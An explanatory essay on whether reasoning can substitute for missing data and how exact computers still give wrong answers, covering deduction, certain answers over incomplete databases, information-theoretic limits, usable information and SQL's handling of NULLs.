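# Whether logic and computation can make up for missing data, and why deterministic computers can be wrong

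## What does it mean for data to be incomplete and for a computer to be wrong?

Data are incomplete when they leave out a fact that the answer to some question depends on. A computer is wrong when its output is false, or when it does something that the people who built it or use it did not want. People were asking about both before anyone had finished building a computer. Charles Babbage, who spent much of his life designing mechanical calculating engines, recalled in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864) that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put the wrong figures in. Babbage said he could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question."

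The politicians' question deserves more patience than that, because it combines two questions. The first is whether reasoning or computing power can make up for missing or wrong data. The second is how a machine that executes its instructions exactly can still give wrong answers or behave in ways that look irrational.

Popular fiction has confused people about both incomplete data and computer error. In a *Star Trek* episode, the ultra-logical Mr. Spock declines to analyse a strange object because he has "insufficient information". Julia Galef, in a talk transcribed in *Communicating rationality to the public*, uses the scene to illustrate the mistaken belief that a rational person waits for all the information before deciding anything. In the film *2001*, the computer HAL 9000 boasts that its whole series is "foolproof and incapable of error", which *Evil AI @ The Movies* lists as an unreasonable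 claim.

### Four reasons for not having the answer

A couple planning a wedding dinner has to tell the caterer how many people are coming. They could fail to have the right number for at least four reasons:

- An aunt has not sent back her reply card. A fact is absent.
- A cousin wrote "2" on her card and someone typed in 3. A recorded fact is false.
- Every card is in and every entry is correct, but nobody has added them up. The couple has not worked out a consequence of facts it already holds.
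- The caterer asked for "the number of guests", and nobody knows whether babies count. The question is ambiguous.

A spreadsheet will add up the cards. The dispute is over what it could do about the aunt, the cousin or the babies, which is much less obvious.

Simple addition can work out consequences of data that nobody had noticed, without adding any new facts. Babbage tells of a friend who came to see part of his Difference Engine calculate tables. Babbage noticed that the engine was in effect solving a quadratic equation (one with a squared unknown), so he set its bells to ring whenever a column of figures went from positive to negative. The right bell rang twice, giving the roots 28 and 30. The table was about the barometer, and the person who made it had never noticed that it involved a quadratic.

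A much larger case dates from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof fills about 17 million lines of code, and the people who checked it found that it relied on no additional unproven assumptions. The hypothesis followed from principles that mathematicians already accepted, but for 167 years they had lacked the argument, and no measurement or observation would have supplied it. The saying that a computer only gives back what people put into it is therefore true in the sense that the result followed from accepted principles, but badly misleading if it suggests that people already knew how to prove it.

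Missing facts and false records are different problems. *Database Querying under Missing Values Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (2026) defines a missing value as one that exists in the outside world but does not appear in the table, and treats every value that does appear as certain. That is a sensible way to isolate one problem, but real records tend to have both. False entries are harder to spot than blanks because a wrong number looks like any other number. In a line from his book on manufacturing, reproduced in MacTutor's *Quotations Charles Babbage*, Babbage gave his opinion that errors from lacking facts are more numerous and last longer than errors from reasoning badly about true ones.

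Computers can sometimes get right answers from false records, so the politicians' question was more reasonable than Babbage allowed. The blog post *Pray-Mister-Babbage problems* (2018) observes that spell-checkers and error-correcting codes are legitimate attempts to do this. A simple error-correcting code sends every digit three times. If 7 is sent as 777 and arrives as 717, the receiving machine takes the majority and recovers the 7. But if the sender mistakenly typed 1 instead of 7, the machine receives 111 and returns 1. The code can repair damage to a correct figure only because the sender supplied that figure more than once.

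Babbage went on to describe something similar. He said he could build his more general machine, the Analytical Engine, so that someone could stop it partway, turn every movable wheel to a different digit, and still find the next calculation correct. He called the property useless and left out the explanation. Presumably the mechanism kept the correct figures somewhere that person could not reach. In any case, the operator had to have already communicated the question to the engine, so the right figures had gone in at the start.

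### Deduction, induction and abduction

Whether reasoning can stand in for facts depends on the kind of reasoning. Philosophers usually distinguish three.

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an example from the textbook chapter *Validity, Soundness, Strength, Cogency*, Alice is older than Bob and Bob is 35, so Alice is at least 35. The premises don't give Alice's exact age, and the deduction can't determine it, but it does establish her minimum age.

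Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general rule, and it can fail even when every observation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of inferring that Louise, a Flemish college student, speaks both Dutch and French because 96 per cent of Flemish college students do. She may belong to the other 4 per cent.

Abduction is proposing a hypothesis that would explain an observation. For example, Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, but someone has just seen them jogging together, so perhaps they have made up. According to the encyclopedia, modern philosophers mostly use the word for a bolder step, accepting the best available explanation as true or probably true. The distinction matters because someone can think of an explanation without having good grounds to believe it.

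The Tim and Harry case also shows how a missing fact can mislead a reasoner. Suppose the two are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. It is still true that they jogged together, but this no longer supports the conclusion that they are friends again. New facts can overturn an induction in the same way, but they cannot overturn a deduction whose premises are true. If Alice is older than Bob and Bob is 35, nothing else we learn about Alice can make her younger than 35. A reasoner using deduction can therefore tell when a missing fact leaves a question open, whereas one using induction or abduction may confidently reach a false conclusion without any warning.

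Deduction can also lead to a false conclusion if a premise is false. Logicians call an argument valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but absurd argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Similarly, a calculating engine that works perfectly can give a wrong answer if it is given wrong figures, which answers the politicians' question.

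A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. Suppose someone argues that John Paul II was a pope because all popes live at the Vatican and he lived there. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would imply that any Swiss Guard living at the Vatican is a pope. One correct output is therefore weak evidence that the method behind it is good.

Ambiguity causes trouble even earlier, because it can leave unclear which argument someone is making. The same encyclopedia gives the example "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries." Someone might add that visiting dignitaries is always boring and conclude that the King and Queen are doing something boring. The argument is valid if the first sentence means that they are visiting some dignitaries, but not if it means that they are the dignitaries who are visiting.

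### Completions, certain answers and priors

In database research, a completion fills in every missing fact in a way that is consistent with what is known. A certain answer is one that is the same in every completion, so it does not depend on the missing facts.

Suppose seventy people have accepted a wedding invitation and six have not replied. Each of the six will either come or stay away, so there are 2⁶ = 64 completions, with headcounts from 70 to 76. The exact headcount is uncertain, but if the room holds 80, everyone will certainly fit, because they fit in all 64 completions. Likewise, Alice is certainly at least 35, because that is true of every age she could be.

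Arenas, Barceló and Monet (2020), in *The Complexity of Counting Problems over Incomplete Databases*, use an example table with two columns, three rows and two blanks. The first row holds a and b. The second holds a blank, which may be a, b or c, followed by a. The third holds a, followed by a blank that may be a or b. The question is whether any row contains the same letter twice.

| Blank in the second row | Blank in the third row | Does a row repeat a letter? |
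|---|---|---|
| a | a | yes |
| a | b | yes |
| b | a | yes |
| b | b | no |
| c | a | yes |
| c | b | no |

Four of the six ways to fill in the two blanks give a yes, so yes is the more common answer but not certain. If we learned that the blank in the third row is "a", yes would be certain, even with the other blank still empty.

"Four out of six" does not mean that the probability of a yes is two thirds. One reason is that the fraction changes if we count finished tables instead of fillings. The first two fillings produce the same finished table, because a database is a set of facts and ignores duplicates. Arenas and colleagues use the word "completion" only for the finished table, so by their definition there are five completions, of which three give a yes. That fraction is not a probability either.

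Whether an answer is certain also depends on whether rows can be added to the table. Arenas and colleagues make what database researchers call the closed-world assumption, under which one may fill in blanks but not add rows that the table gives no reason to expect. For the wedding, that means no uninvited guests. If each of the six invitees who haven't replied might bring a partner, the headcount could reach 82, and there would no longer be a certain answer about the room.

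Many questions have no certain answer, but people still have to make decisions, such as how much food to order. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (2026) notes a common complaint that certain answers are often too pessimistic. To give a more useful answer, a reasoner has to treat some completions as more likely than others. This requires a prior, which is the set of probabilities the reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data in question. If the couple thinks each silent invitee has a one-in-three chance of coming, they should expect 72 guests.

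New evidence then changes the figure by a rule. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the final probability of a statement S after learning evidence E is

P_f(S) = P_i(S/E),

that is, the probability the reasoner initially gave to S on the supposition that E is true. When the couple hears that the aunt has booked a hotel room, it replaces "one in three" with whatever chance it would have given, beforehand, to an aunt with a hotel room. The rule is exact. The one in three is not on any of the reply cards, though, and the couple had to bring it from somewhere else.

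### Repeatable and correct

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output from the same input and starting state. This doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but if you mistype a price when adding up a bill, it will give you the wrong total.

Suppose a calculator converts miles to kilometres by multiplying by 1.852, which is the factor for nautical miles. The factor for ordinary miles is about 1.609. A runner who enters 26.2, the length of a marathon in miles, gets 48.5, but a marathon is about 42.2 kilometres. She will get 48.5 however many times she tries. She can't learn whether the factor is right by repeating the calculation, because a calculator with the right factor would be just as consistent. Some other checks would mislead her, such as entering 0, which gives the correct answer even with the wrong factor.

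A specification states explicitly what a system is to do, whether as a written requirement, a formula or a score to maximise. Intended behaviour is what the designers or users want the system to do, whether or not anyone put it in the specification. If the specification gave the factor as 1.609 and a programmer typed 1.852, the program breaks its specification. If the specification itself gave 1.852, the program meets it but still gives the runner a false distance. The mathematician Alan Turing called this kind of mistake an error of conclusion, as opposed to a physical fault. The same calculator, with the same factor, gives right answers to a sailor converting nautical miles.

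The people who checked the Riemann proof had to consider this difference too. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A checking program can establish that the steps prove a particular formal statement, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis rather than an easier, related one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified "both the statement and the proof".

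Suppose the calculator's specification had read only "convert miles to kilometres". The programmer would have had to choose which mile to use, and both choices would have fit the specification. They are two completions of an incomplete record, which lacks a fact about what somebody wanted. Specifications are generally incomplete data about their designers' wishes, which is why the problem of missing facts overlaps so much with the problem of computers going wrong while following their instructions. The programmer could not have learned which mile to use by taking more care over the multiplication, but could have learned it by asking a runner or, quite possibly, by noticing that the company sold the calculator in sports shops.

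## Can logic supply a fact that was not given?

Even with careful thought, the couple's caterer cannot deduce from the other reply cards whether the aunt is coming. The conclusion of a valid deduction is true in every situation where its premises are true, and the cards that have arrived are consistent both with the aunt coming and with her staying at home. "She is coming" doesn't follow from the cards because it would be false if she stayed at home, and "she is not coming" doesn't follow because it would be false if she came.

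This holds for any premises and any fact. If a statement could be true or false given the premises, no valid derivation from them settles it, however long. A faster computer can produce more derivations per second, but only from the same premises.

### Socrates and the hemlock

A famous deduction seems to show that logic can supply a fact that was not given: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and therefore Socrates is mortal. Someone who accepts the premises can apparently learn that Socrates is mortal without seeing him die.

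Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues that the knowledge that Socrates is mortal comes from observation, not logic. If being mortal is part of the definition of "human", then "all humans are mortal" is true by definition, but nobody can know that Socrates is human until they have observed that he is mortal, and by then they don't need the argument. If people instead recognise humans by their shape, clothes and speech, then anyone can see that Socrates is human, but "all humans are mortal" becomes a generalisation from people who have died, and Socrates could be an exception. A statement that is true by logic alone is true in every possible world, so it can't help anyone find out which world they live in.

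Yudkowsky thinks a program that only does logic can still do some useful work. For example, a database might contain the rule that all humans are mortal. An operator looks at Socrates, decides that he is human and enters that fact. The database outputs that he is mortal. The operator connects this with the cup in his hand, decides that she wants him to live, and knocks the cup away. The database helped, but the operator did nearly all the work. She picked Socrates out from his surroundings, put him in a useful category, understood the output and cared about it.

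The rules of logic permit the database's one step, to "Socrates is mortal", but they also permit countless others and don't rank them. Nothing in the rules makes the moment a man raises a cup of hemlock a good time to ask whether he is mortal. When Yudkowsky wrote this, programs were poor at choosing which steps to take, and people had to guide them. By 2026 AI models were choosing the steps of proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. This greatly expands what computers can do with premises, but the argument about the aunt still holds, because it covers every valid derivation, no matter who or what chooses the steps.

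### When the missing fact makes no difference

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque seems to lack a fact needed to solve it. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Over 80 per cent of people choose "cannot be determined", according to Preposterous Universe's *Are You a Cognitive Miser?* (2009), a blog post written when the puzzle appeared in *Scientific American*. Readers of a puzzle column did a little better, according to Lifewire's *The Logic Question Almost Everyone Gets Wrong*. About 68 per cent chose "cannot be determined" and 28 per cent chose "yes", even though the column had warned them that the question was not all it seemed.

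The answer is yes. Anne is either married or not, which gives two completions:

| Anne | Jack looking at Anne | Anne looking at George | Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| married | married at married | married at unmarried | yes |
| unmarried | married at unmarried | unmarried at unmarried | yes |

A little algebra shows why Anne's status drops out. Let j, a and g stand for "Jack is married", "Anne is married" and "George is married". The question is whether this is true:

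(j and not a) or (a and not g).

Since j is true and g is false, the statement reduces to "not a, or a", which is true whatever a is. The reasoning doesn't reveal whether Anne is married. As a set of solutions from the University of Toronto points out, it doesn't identify the married person in the answer either, so the question "Which married person is looking at which unmarried person?" can't be answered.

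Now suppose that Jack is unmarried too. The formula reduces to a, so the answer depends on whether Anne is married, and the popular choice becomes correct. Anne's status is missing from both versions, so noticing that it is missing doesn't show which version has a definite answer. To find out, you have to try every case, which requires knowing what the cases are. If Anne might be Jack's dog, the original version has a third case, in which no married person is looking at an unmarried person, and "yes" is no longer certain.

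In general, logic can answer a question despite a gap in the data if the question has a certain answer, meaning one that stays the same however the gap is filled. With a short list of blanks, anyone can check for such an answer by trying every completion. Some problems have infinitely many completions, which can't all be checked one by one, but a single proof may still cover them all. In 1929 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", anything true in every situation that fits the premises can be derived from them in a finite number of steps.

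The Big Questions' *Rational Irrationality* (2009) compares Levesque's puzzle to a piece of mathematics. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that nobody can write as a fraction of two whole numbers. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power be rational? Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, then x is itself an example. If x is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

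x^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

That is an irrational number raised to an irrational power, and the result is 2, which is rational. Either case gives an example, so the proof works without anyone knowing which case is true.

The puzzle doesn't contain enough information to determine whether Anne is married, so someone would have to ask her. But whether x is rational follows from the ordinary axioms of mathematics, and mathematicians proved in the 1930s that it is irrational. A missing fact, like Anne's marital status, can feel the same as a missing calculation, like the one for x, to a person who doesn't know the answer.

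### The scandal of deduction

In the 1950s the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. By this measure a valid conclusion never adds information to its premises, because they already rule out everything it rules out. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would give mathematicians no new information, because they already accept the principles it would follow from. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called the problem of explaining how deduction can then teach anybody anything the "scandal of deduction", by analogy with the "scandal of induction", the failure of philosophers to justify induction.

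Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Deduction cannot increase depth information, which takes account of every contradiction hidden in a set of statements, but it can increase surface information, which takes account only of the contradictions that show up at a given level of analysis. It does so when an argument introduces new objects, as when someone proves a theorem about a triangle by drawing an extra line. This account fits a lot of mathematics but not Levesque's puzzle, whose solution introduces nobody besides Jack, Anne and George. By Hintikka's measure, solving the puzzle adds no information, even though most people get it wrong.

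A simpler diagnosis is that the measure suits only an ideal reasoner. In the standard logic of knowledge, which Hintikka did much to found, anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Such a reasoner would know whether the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms as soon as it learned them. Ordinary probability theory makes the same idealisation. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it cannot represent a mathematician who thinks a conjecture is 70 per cent likely to follow from the axioms.

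Real reasoners need time to work out each consequence of what they know. Suppose 100 people invited to a wedding haven't replied. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of replies, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Someone who sees that the worst case for the room is that all 100 come can work out whether everyone is sure to fit with one addition. That person has no more facts about the guests than the computer has, but can deduce the answer before the wedding.

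### Mathematics as the case with no missing data

Mathematics is the clearest case of reasoning that needs no more data. The Riemann hypothesis was one example, and the invariant subspace problem is another. When someone spins a globe, nearly every point on it moves, but the axis stays where it was. Mathematicians call a line like this an invariant subspace, because the rotation sends every point on it to a point on it. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a way that respects adding and scaling. If the space has finitely many dimensions and its coordinates are complex numbers, every linear operator has such a line. The problem asks what happens with infinitely many dimensions. Take ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. It is the standard example of a Hilbert space, meaning roughly a space with lengths and angles.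 Does every operator on it that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor have an invariant subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space? (The subspace must also be closed, which means that it contains its own limits.)

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for compact operators, which are similar to finite-dimensional ones. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles need not be defined. The question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer was yes, but within days someone found a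 gap in their argument, and they withdrew it. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper that reached the same conclusion.

Logic cannot supply a fact that was not given. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator on ℓ² with no invariant subspace of the required kind. The construction starts from operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. Claude coupled copies of these operators by tiny perturbations, using larger and larger spaces, and took the limit. Claude then assumed that the limiting operator has such a subspace and derived a contradiction.

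Anthropic also posted a version in Lean, the proof-checking language that Alpöge used for the Riemann hypothesis, so it is possible to list exactly what the proof assumes. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild, in which the auditors traced the proof through 55,855 definitions, lemmas and other components. Apart from the rules of Lean's own logic, they found only its three standard axioms, none of which is a measurement or observation. Roughly speaking, the axioms let a mathematician treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as one.

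Gallardo, Cowen and Enflo therefore had all the facts they needed but still announced the wrong answer. Complete data doesn't prevent mistakes in reasoning.

According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction on November 5 from a result that OpenAI had obtained in October on an easier, related question. Claude had its proof by November 14. The construction also followed from the axioms, so reading it gave Claude no new premise, and a logically omniscient reasoner would not have needed it. For a reasoner with limited time, it was presumably a valuable shortcut.

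Axioms can also leave a question open, as the reply cards do. The continuum hypothesis is the conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Gödel and later Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. More computing power won't change that, and an answer requires a new axiom. Even after years of searching for a proof, a mathematician may not know whether a question needs a new axiom or is just difficult. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether a proof of it exists.

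### Long arguments from doubtful premises

A mathematical proof can run to millions of steps because each step preserves truth completely. Premises about people and events are rarely that reliable. Suppose that an argument depends on n of them and that each is true with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999ⁿ:

| Number of premises | Probability that all are true |
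|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

An argument with ten such premises is nearly as reliable as a proof, but one with a thousand probably contains a false premise, even though nobody would object to any of them individually.

These figures are only the minimum probability that the argument guarantees for its conclusion, because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. The 0.37 also depends on the premises being independent. If all thousand premises come from one guest list that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, they are all true with probability 0.999.

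Computers can run billions of steps without this decay because engineers leave a margin for error at each one. In one older family of chips, a component that sends a "low" signal must keep it below 0.4 volts, but the component that receives it treats anything below 0.8 volts as low. Each step removes small deviations before they accumulate, which is a large part of why logic works so well for proving things about chips. Statements about people have no such margin, and a person may have to take back an everyday conclusion altogether. For example, someone who hears a burglar alarm may conclude that there is a burglar, then learn of an earthquake that could have set it off.

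### Why processing a report cannot improve it

Information theory sets an exact limit on how much anyone can learn from an unreliable report. For example, you can use it to calculate how much you learn about a fair coin toss when a friend tells you the result over a phone line so bad that you hear the wrong result 10 per cent of the time.

The unit of measurement is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If something has probability f of happening, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

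H₂(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

Before the call, f is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit. After you hear "heads", the chance that the coin actually landed tails is 0.1, and the uncertainty is H₂(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The call is right 90 per cent of the time, but it carries only about 0.53 bits, because bits measure how much it reduced the uncertainty. Boulder Theoretical Biophysics' *Neuroscience Mini-course* (2019) derives the general formula, 1 − H₂(f), for the most information that a channel with error rate f can carry per use.

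The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when someone works on the report. Let F be the fact, R the report, and C anything that someone computes from the report. Write I(F; R) for the information that R carries about F. The theorem is

I(F; C) ≤ I(F; R).

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information in two things together is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds to it. Applying the rule to R and C in each order gives two lines:

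I(F; R, C) = I(F; R) + I(F; C | R) = I(F; R)

I(F; R, C) = I(F; C) + I(F; R | C) ≥ I(F; C)

In the first line, I(F; C | R) is what C adds about F for someone who already has R, which is zero because C came from R. In the second line, the added term can't be negative, because on average information never increases uncertainty. The left-hand sides are the same, so I(F; R) is at least as large as I(F; C).

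For the coin, this means that no processing can extract more than 0.53 bits from the report. Even the largest computer in the world, given the word you heard, could guess the result correctly only 90 per cent of the time. Processing can easily lose information. If you pass the word on over an equally bad line, the person at the other end hears the right result 82 per cent of the time and gets only 0.32 bits.

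Phoning the friend again does help. If the errors on the two calls are independent, the two reports together carry about 0.74 bits. After three calls, the majority answer is right about 97 per cent of the time. This is the same method as sending each digit three times, and it works because each call gets a new report from someone who saw the coin.

The theorem depends on C being connected to the fact only through the report. If the computer also has a photograph of the coin, it can do better than 90 per cent, because the photograph is another source of data. The calculation also depends on the coin being fair and the error rate being 10 per cent. These assumptions, called priors, were not part of the phone report.

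### Information that a limited reasoner can use

The data processing inequality implies that decrypting a message can't increase the information in it, because decryption is a form of processing. This seems absurd, since armies have gone to great lengths to decrypt messages and found it useful.

The explanation is that the standard measure counts everything that a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for reasoners with limits. First, choose a set V of prediction methods that the reasoner is able to use. Each method takes in a report and outputs probabilities for the fact. Score a method by the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, so that lower scores are better. Let H_V(F | R) be the best score that any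 method in V can achieve with the report, and H_V(F) the best score without it. The usable information, which they call V-information, is the improvement:

I_V(R → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | R).

V-information equals the standard measure if V contains every possible method. If V contains only what a human reader can do, an encrypted message has almost no V-information, and decrypting the message increases it.

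The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and it completely determines whether the smaller one is above 80. By the standard measure nothing is missing, but most people can't see the answer by looking. Once someone has worked out that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anybody can. The calculation produced no new fact about 8,633, but it produced an answer that people could use. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes a minute with pencil and paper, and is easier than finding those factors from 8,633. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse.

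The data processing inequality is a theorem about the standard measure, and V-information is a different quantity that doesn't obey the same rule. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create V-information "in violation of" the inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also calls this a violation. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the better description, which is that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable.

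Xu and colleagues prove that a report that is statistically independent of a fact carries no V-information about it for any reasoner. Processing the report doesn't help, because anything computed from it is also independent of the fact. They also prove that shrinking the set of methods can never improve the best score, so no limited reasoner can beat the unlimited one. For the coin, at least about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after one phone call, whatever processing a reasoner does. Computation can only bring a weak reasoner closer to that limit.

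Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation can create information. Their examples include mathematicians, who get new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both short, but the trained system contained megabytes of chess knowledge. By standard measures of information it had learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues reasonably take as a sign that those measures leave something out.

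Their alternative starts from compression. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T. Choose the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

(length of P) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data using P's probabilities).

The first part is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a reasoner with that much time can find. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that reasoner. Both depend on the time limit. Suppose a program stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking binary digits. By the standard measure, these digits contain at most 256 bits of randomness, because the key determines all of them. If secure programs of this kind exist, as cryptographers believe, a reasoner with limited time and no key will find close to a million bits of randomness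 and almost no structure.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the output from random data. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they got more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of work to run.

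In all three cases, the first row and the rule completely determine the last row, so an observer with enough time could run the rule and have no uncertainty about the result. The "created" information therefore consists of consequences that a limited observer had not worked out, as in mathematics. Finzi and colleagues also emphasise that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. A computer could learn a great deal about rule 54 by studying it for a year, but the caterer would still have to phone the aunt to get the missing fact.

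## What do databases and statisticians do about missing entries?

A hospital or tax office may have thousands of blanks in its records, and it usually has to use the records before anyone can fill them in. Database researchers have mostly studied what follows from the entries that are present, while statisticians have mostly studied why the others are missing.

Here is part of a clinic's table:

| Patient | Age | Drug allergy |
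|---|---|---|
| Amir | 30 | penicillin |
| Beth | 52 | none |
| Carol | | |

Carol certainly has an age, but her blank allergy entry is harder to interpret because it could mean that she has no allergies or that nobody asked. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that found 23 different uses of the standard marker for a blank. The marker can mean that the question doesn't apply, that a value exists but nobody knows it, that the data are dirty, or that someone knows the value and prefers not to record it.

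### What a missing row means

Under the closed-world assumption, which the wedding headcount relied on, anything not recorded is taken to be false. If an airline's timetable lists flights to Lisbon only at 7.10 and 18.40, a passenger concludes that there is no flight at noon, although no entry rules one out. The assumption is safe here because the airline decides which flights exist and has every reason to list them all.

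Now suppose the clinic keeps a separate list of patients' allergies, with one row for each allergy it knows about, and Carol isn't on it. A nurse who read this list like a timetable, taking a missing entry to mean no allergy, would conclude that Carol can have penicillin, and might kill her. The list may be incomplete because the clinic doesn't decide who is allergic to what, and only finds out if somebody asks or something goes wrong.

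The nurse needs the open-world assumption, under which a row that isn't in the table may be true or false. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) defines it as allowing any database you get by filling in the blanks, and any larger database that contains one of those.

"Is anyone allergic to penicillin?" has the certain answer yes either way, because adding rows doesn't remove Amir's. "Is everyone free of latex allergy?" can never have the certain answer yes in an open world, because the next row added might record a latex allergy. The clinic can only rule out an allergy by recording that somebody checked, so Beth's "none" is much more useful than a blank. But the open-world assumption would make a timetable nearly useless. If it listed no flight at noon, passengers would still have to ask the airline whether there was one.

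### SQL and the third truth value

Most business databases use the query language SQL, which marks a blank as NULL. When a query compares NULL with anything, the result is neither true nor false but a third truth value, unknown. SQL then combines truth values by fixed rules:

- NOT unknown is unknown.
- Unknown AND false is false, but unknown AND true is unknown.
- Unknown OR true is true, but unknown OR false is unknown.
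- Unknown combined with unknown, by AND or by OR, is unknown.

These rules look sensible. For example, if one half of an "or" is true, the other half doesn't matter. But suppose a receptionist asks for every patient who satisfies `age = 30 OR age <> 30`, where `<>` means "is not equal to". Every patient's age is either 30 or not 30, so the query should return all three patients.

| Patient | age = 30 | age <> 30 | Whole condition |
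|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | true | false | true |
| Beth | false | true | true |
| Carol | unknown | unknown | unknown |

SQL returns only rows for which the condition evaluates to true, so it drops Carol, even though her row satisfies the condition whatever her age is. This happens because SQL evaluates each comparison separately and then combines the two unknowns without tracking that both depend on the same age. If the condition had been "age = 30 or allergic to latex", unknown would have been the right result for her.

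Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, call an omission like this a false negative, and show that SQL can also produce false positives, which are answers that aren't certain. Suppose the nurse wants a list of patients in the clinic's table who are not allergic to penicillin. The condition `allergy <> 'penicillin'` correctly returns only Beth. But a programmer could also ask for every patient for whom no row exists with that patient's name and a penicillin allergy. When SQL searches for such a row for Carol, the comparison comes out unknown, so it discards the row and finds nothing. The "no row exists" condition is then true, and Carol goes on the list of people who can have penicillin. The two queries mean the same thing in English, and they give the same answer on a table without blanks.

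Guagliardo and Libkin provisionally treat false positives as worse than false negatives, because false positives give false information, whereas false negatives only leave out some true information. That ranking is right for the nurse but would be wrong for a clinic trying to reach everyone who may have received a contaminated drug.

SQL treats unknown inconsistently. Aref and colleagues point out that a query in effect treats it as false, but a rule about what may go into the table treats it as true. If a clinic for adults required every patient to be at least 18, its database would still accept Carol with no age recorded, but a search for patients aged 18 or over would not find her.

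Aref and colleagues want to abolish both the third truth value and the blanks. In the two-valued version they describe, comparing a blank with a known value always gives false. They report that this changes the result of only one query in two standard benchmark collections, and that users in one study preferred it by roughly two to one. It would put Carol back in the results for `age = 30 or not (age = 30)`, because the second half would be true. Unfortunately, `not (allergy = 'penicillin')` would also be true, which would put her back on the nurse's list. And `age <> 30` would be false, so the receptionist's original query would still omit her.

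To get rid of the blanks themselves, they would split up the table, putting ages in one table and allergies in another, so that Carol has no row in either. This is tidier, and a programmer can easily check whether she has a row. But somebody still has to decide what a missing row means, which is again the choice between a closed and an open world.

### What certain answers cost

Trying every completion soon becomes impractical. If ten patients' ages are missing and each could be anything from 0 to 119, there are 120¹⁰ completions to try, or about 6 × 10²⁰.

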